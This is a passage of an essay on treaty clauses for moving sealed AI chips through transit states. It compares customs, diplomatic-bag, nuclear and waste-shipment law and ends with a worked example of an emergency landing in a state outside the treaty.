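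Having the verification body sign the treaty would not get around this. A 1986 convention applies much the same rule to treaties that involve international organisations, and the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025) finds that the principle caused little debate among the drafters.

The simplest remedy is to avoid landing in states that haven't joined the treaty. A fully loaded Boeing 777 freighter can fly about 9,200 km, so it can reach Anchorage from Taipei (about 7,500 km) without stopping. São Paulo is almost 19,000 km from Taipei, but a shipment could get there by way of Anchorage and Miami. If the United States and Brazil had both joined, every stop after Taipei would be in a party state. Flight planners choose alternate airports before take-off, and the verification body could ask for alternates in party states, but a captain with a fire on board will still land at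 the nearest runway, even if it is in a non-party state.

Governments could also send chips on military aircraft, which foreign officials generally may not search without permission, but this protection can fail. In February 2011, Argentine customs officers searched a US Air Force C-17 at Ezeiza airport in Buenos Aires and seized its cargo, according to AFP's *Argentina, US in diplomatic spat after cargo seized* (2011). The aircraft had brought equipment for a police training course. Worldcrunch's *US, Argentina in Diplomatic Spat over Mysterious Air Force Cargo* reports that officers found items that were not on the list both governments had approved, and that the plane flew home empty after 48 hours. Argentina was the destination and had agreed to the course, so a transit state with no agreement might be even less tolerant.

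If no suitable route exists, the verification body could refuse to approve the shipment. The *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989), which has 191 parties according to the United Nations, bans trade in such waste with non-parties but lets it pass through a non-party if the exporting side notifies that country first. A chip agreement could be stricter about transit. The threat of losing freight might persuade some hubs to join, though a few pallets of servers a week would be a tiny share of a busy airport's freight. Refusal would also punish a recipient who had followed every rule but could only be reached through a non-party.

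A separate transit agreement is more flexible, because a country could accept the transit clauses without accepting limits on its own AI training. The Basel Convention allows separate agreements with non-parties if they protect the environment equally well. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear safeguards arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Since Taiwan would probably need a special agreement just to send chips, that agreement could include the transit clauses.

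A hostile government could sign a transit agreement, learn the routes and then withdraw while a shipment was in the air. The TIR Convention handles this risk well. Under the original text published by the United Nations, withdrawal takes effect only after 15 months, and carnets that customs accepted before then stay valid.

The verification body would probably use routes through treaty parties where possible, rely on transit agreements with hubs that are hard to avoid, and refuse shipments when neither is available. None of these measures fully deals with an emergency landing.

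### Status, notice and seals

The clauses below would bind the treaty's parties and any country with a transit agreement. Their wording is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. "Registered cargo" means AI chips that the verification body ("the Body") has inspected, packed in sealed inner enclosures and entered on its register.

Servers on their way to a company's data centre are ordinary commercial goods, so a transit state can demand an export permit for them or hold them for a creditor. A clause on **legal status** would change that. It could be modelled on the IAEA's immunity for property in its custody. The International Law Commission's draft articles on diplomatic bags (1989) add that a transit state must let a bag enter and leave free of duty, though it may charge for storage and haulage. They also protect bags when the governments involved do not recognise each other, but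 only bags for delegations to international organisations. Chips from Taiwan would need a similar rule.

> *Illustrative:* Registered cargo is in the Body's custody from sealing until receipt. Its ownership does not change. A transit Party shall not require a licence for it, levy duty on it or seize it for a private claim. These duties apply whether or not the governments concerned recognise each other.

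**Advance notice** would tell officers in transit states what is in the crates. The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) already requires such notice for nuclear shipments. For waste shipments, the Basel Convention requires both notice and consent. A transit party has 60 days to reply, and the waste normally may not leave the exporting country until that party consents in writing. If the party has waived written consent, the shipment may proceed after 60 days without a reply.

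Sixty days is too long for chips, but the Basel Convention also lets one consent cover regular shipments for up to 12 months if they use the same customs offices. This would suit a factory that sends racks through the same hub every week. But a hostile state would learn from the notice where to look. The nuclear convention requires parties to protect information they receive in confidence, and the verification body could also hold back the seal numbers until shortly before arrival.

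> *Illustrative:* The Body shall notify each transit Party at least 14 days before dispatch. A Party that does not object within seven days consents. Consent may cover regular shipments for 12 months. The Body shall supply seal numbers 24 hours before arrival, and the Party shall keep them confidential.

The treaty would have to give verification inspectors' seals the same standing that customs seals have under TIR. It would also need a technical annex with photographs of the seals, so that an officer could tell a real one from a copy.

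> *Illustrative:* Customs authorities shall accept an intact verification seal as they accept their own, and national law shall give it the same protection. Officers may add seals, but shall not remove a verification seal except as this Agreement allows.

### When customs may open an enclosure

A customs officer can accept that a seal is genuine and still want to inspect the goods. The nearest model for a **presumption against opening** is TIR's general rule against examining sealed goods in transit. *Annex 9* (2025), the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) standards on border procedures, has a weaker version for air cargo. Under it, states should not normally require physical examination of imports and exports, and should use modern screening where practicable. It is doubtful whether this covers goods that are only changing planes. For chips, the presumption could apply only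 to the inner enclosures, leaving customs free to search the outer container.

A treaty clause could read, "Officers may open the outer container and may weigh, scan and examine the inner enclosures from outside. They shall not open an inner enclosure unless this Agreement permits it."

The **permitted grounds** for inspection need to be narrower than TIR's "exceptional cases", which lets the officer decide what is exceptional. The test for consular bags, "serious reason to believe" that something improper is inside, is a better starting point. A chip treaty could turn it into a closed list and require the officer to record the reason in writing. The list has to include Security Council decisions because they would prevail over the treaty anyway.

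Transit states will want national security to count as a ground for searching shipments, but a government could use it to justify almost any search. Leaving it out of the treaty would have some effect, because the GATT's security exception excuses breaches of the GATT, not of a separate AI agreement. However, some hubs might refuse to sign a treaty that omits it.

A treaty could say, "Customs may request that a shipment be opened if (a) a seal is broken or does not match the notice; (b) a scan, detector or sniffer dog indicates explosives, drugs or undeclared goods; (c) it has specific and credible information that the shipment contains any of these; or (d) a Security Council decision requires inspection. Customs shall give the reason in writing."

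A **right to a witness**, modelled on the rule for consular bags, keeps a justified search from destroying the evidence. But the witness must be able to enter the country. *Annex 9* recommends that states admit passengers and crew without visas after a diversion, which doesn't cover an inspector who flies in to meet the cargo. The clause should also prevent the verification body from blocking a search by not sending a witness, just as the IAEA may not delay a uranium shipment.

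> *Illustrative:* Officers shall not open an inner enclosure unless a witness from the Body is present. The Party shall admit the witness without a visa. If the Party has complied but no witness arrives within 48 hours, officers may open the enclosure while the Body watches by video.

### Delay, return and resealing

The treaty would need a **time limit on detention**, because an officer who may not open a crate could still keep it. The International Law Commission warned that detaining a diplomatic bag puts it under the other state's control and may raise suspicions of a secret examination. The same would be true of servers in a customs warehouse. *Annex 9* sets a goal of three hours for releasing goods that need no examination, but a witness might take 24 to 36 hours to reach a remote airport. A limit of 72 hours should leave enough time for the witness to arrive and the officers to finish.

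> *Illustrative:* Customs shall release registered cargo within 72 hours of requesting an opening. Until then, the cargo shall stay in a room that neither customs nor the Body can enter alone. A Party may not extend the limit by refusing entry to a witness.

A **return-to-sender** rule, which also exists for consular bags, would let the verification body have a crate sent back unopened if it thinks a transit state's request to open it is a pretext. Under the Basel Convention, the exporting state must take back waste that cannot reach its destination if nobody can arrange another safe way to dispose of it, and transit parties may not "oppose, hinder or prevent" its return. Because this rule could return a smuggler's goods to him, the transit state should be able to send an officer to watch the crate being opened at the place of dispatch. The officer would learn whether the suspicion was right,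 and the transit state would have little to gain from inventing one. Suspected explosives need an exception because a crate that might contain a bomb cannot go back by air.

> *Illustrative:* The Body may decline an opening and return the cargo to its place of dispatch. The transit Party shall not hinder the return and may send an officer to watch the opening there. The Body may not decline an opening if there is serious reason to suspect explosives.

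A clause on **recording and resealing** can build on the record TIR already requires by adding detail and extending the duty to police and intelligence services. For ordinary handovers, the Basel Convention has a sensible rule that each person who takes charge of a waste shipment signs the document that travels with it.

The treaty could say, for example, "Any official who opens registered cargo shall record the reason, the times, the people present, the enclosures opened and the old and new seal numbers. The official and the witness shall both reseal it. The Party shall send the record and any film to the Body within 24 hours."

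### Emergencies, disputes and national law

The emergency clause has to cover both fires and unexpected landings. If a crate is on fire, nobody should have to wait for a witness before responding. If an aircraft lands in a country that never agreed to receive its cargo, the local authorities should still protect the shipment. Scher and colleagues' draft does not state that country's duties.

The International Law Commission's draft on diplomatic bags requires a state where a bag lands unexpectedly to protect it as a planned transit state would and to help it leave promptly. The commission said the state must take reasonable measures to look after the bag but does not have to guarantee the result. These duties begin only when the state knows about the situation, so a chip crate should carry a phone number that someone answers at any hour.

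> *Illustrative:* Officials may open registered cargo at once to prevent imminent danger to life. A Party where such cargo lands unexpectedly shall keep it safe, inform the Body immediately and help the cargo leave.

Existing courts are too slow for **rapid dispute settlement**. TIR allows three months just to appoint the arbitrators. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can order a state to release a detained ship in return for a financial guarantee, but this usually takes about a month. Sports arbitrators at the Olympics normally decide within 24 hours because they are already on site. A chip panel could work at that speed if its members were on call and its task was small. In a day, it could decide whether customs had given a permitted reason and where the crate should go, but not whether a tip was true. The nuclear convention requires each party to name a point of contact.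 If a chip treaty did the same, a telephone call between contacts would probably settle most disagreements before they reached the panel.

> *Illustrative:* Each Party shall name a contact who is available at all times. If the contacts cannot settle a dispute within six hours, a standing panel shall decide within 24 hours whether customs may open the cargo or must release or return it. The enclosures shall stay sealed until the panel decides.

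None of this will help at the airport unless countries also **change their customs laws**. An officer in Kuala Lumpur applies Malaysian statutes, and in both Malaysia and Singapore a treaty normally has no effect in local law until the country legislates. The nuclear convention requires parties to maintain a legal framework for protecting material, and the Basel Convention requires laws against illegal traffic, but both leave much of the detail to governments. A chip treaty should specify which areas of law to change, because an exemption from export controls alone would leave officers' other powers in place.

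The verification body should also wait until the new laws are in force before using an airport. TIR parties publish lists of the customs offices they have approved for TIR journeys, and a similar list could show which airports are ready.

> *Illustrative:* Before it receives registered cargo, each Party shall bring its customs, free-zone, export-control, aviation-security and seizure laws into line with this Agreement. It shall make unauthorised removal of a verification seal an offence and publish a list of the airports that apply these rules.

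### Immunity or conditional access?

Under these clauses, customs officers may have an enclosure opened, but only for a listed reason and normally with a witness. Negotiators could instead give the cargo full immunity, like a diplomatic bag.

Immunity is simple to apply because a customs officer only has to follow a rule never to open the crate. If the treaty instead listed grounds for opening it, the officer would have to interpret them, and his superiors could exploit them. Immunity would also prevent a hostile government from using a false tip to inspect the monitoring hardware. It would be less open to abuse for chips than it is for embassies. Nobody can verify what is in a diplomatic bag, as Denza points out, but international inspectors would check a chip shipment at both ends. A smuggler would therefore need to deceive or bribe them twice, or remove his goods in transit without leaving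 a trace.

Smuggling goods inside a sealed crate would be difficult but possible, and criminals would know which crates customs could not open. An inspector who took a bribe at dispatch could let a gang ship drugs, weapons or undeclared chips under the treaty's seal. The transit state would carry much of the risk without having chosen the inspectors. One well-publicised case might make several transit hubs withdraw from the treaty.

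Conditional access gives those governments a reason to join. They can act on a good tip, and the possibility of an opening discourages anyone from corrupting the inspectors. But a hostile transit state may always find a reason to demand one. If it handled 100 shipments a year and had every one opened, at three and a half hours each, the witnesses would spend 350 hours on openings, which a hub's four inspectors could manage. The verification body would keep its evidence, but each shipment might lose a day or so, and the transit state's officers would see inside the servers 100 times. Returning the crates unopened would prevent that, but the chips would not arrive. The verification body could then only route shipments elsewhere, so conditional access is riskiest at hubs that have no substitute.

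Conditional access still seems the better default, mainly because full immunity would do little if the important hubs refused to grant it. Negotiators could make an exception for the verification body's own property, such as monitoring devices and the keys inside them, because these items are small and international inspectorates already have immunity for similar equipment. Pairs of governments that trust each other could also agree to give chip shipments the full protection of diplomatic bags. The International Law Commission noted that states were free to do this for consular bags.

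### An unplanned landing

Suppose a cargo plane is carrying 30 servers from Taipei to Frankfurt, each in its own sealed enclosure. A smoke warning forces the captain to land in a country that has joined neither the AI agreement nor a transit agreement. The country belongs to the WTO and, like nearly every country, to ICAO. A customs officer comes aboard and asks to open one of the crates.

1. **The landing.** The routing rules have already done what they could, since no rule can keep a burning aircraft in the air. The emergency clause does not bind this country, so it has no treaty duty to guard the servers or call the verification body. The airline can make the call if its contract requires it to.

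2. **The request.** The officer does not have to recognise the verification seal or choose from the permitted grounds. The Chicago Convention offers a little help. In a passage quoted by GlobalSpec, a supplier of technical standards, states undertake to prevent "unnecessary delays to aircraft, crews, passengers and cargo". But they promise to follow ICAO's customs practices only as far as they find practicable, and WTO rules allow reasonable checks. The captain can show the papers, put the officer in touch with the verification body and suggest a scan. He cannot lawfully refuse a valid order to open the crate.

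3. **The wait for a witness.** The right to a witness has no force here. The verification body can ask for one, and a nearby embassy of a party might send a diplomat while an inspector applies for a visa. If an inspector was already travelling as a member of the crew, *Annex 9* would at least support letting him into the country. Customs may agree to wait, but no treaty clause limits how long it can hold the crate in the meantime.

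4. **An attempt to take the crate back.** Return to sender does not bind this country either. *Annex 9* has a rule that lets goods go back or on to another destination without new licences, but it covers goods consigned to the country concerned, and these were going to Germany. It also applies only if nobody has broken local law, which might include a permit rule like Malaysia's. The sender needs the government's goodwill, and possibly permission for another aircraft to land.

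5. **The opening.** The officer opens one enclosure. The duty to record and reseal does not apply to him, but the airline can require its crew to film what they are allowed to film, note the times and ask for a signed receipt. The rapid-dispute panel has no jurisdiction. A government could complain to the WTO, but a ruling would come far too late to help.

6. **Arrival in Frankfurt.** Germany is a party, so the clauses apply again. Inspectors accept the 29 enclosures whose seals are intact, after checking them for damage, and put the other one in quarantine. If the suspect crate has stayed behind, *Annex 9* protects the airline from a German fine for the missing cargo, provided that it reports a valid reason and corrects the manifest.

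While the aircraft is on the ground, packing the servers in separate enclosures helps more than any of the treaty clauses. The officer wanted to see only one crate, so the verification body has lost continuity of knowledge for one server and kept it for the rest. If he had insisted on opening all 30 crates, the separate enclosures would not have helped.

There may also be time to obtain consent on the spot. Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires written acceptance, but the document can be short. The verification body could keep a one-page transit agreement ready, covering a single shipment and setting out the rules on witnesses, return and resealing. The customs officer probably could not sign it for his country, but the foreign minister could. A government with no particular interest in the servers might be glad to have somebody else take responsibility for them,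 though one that wants to examine them has no reason to sign.
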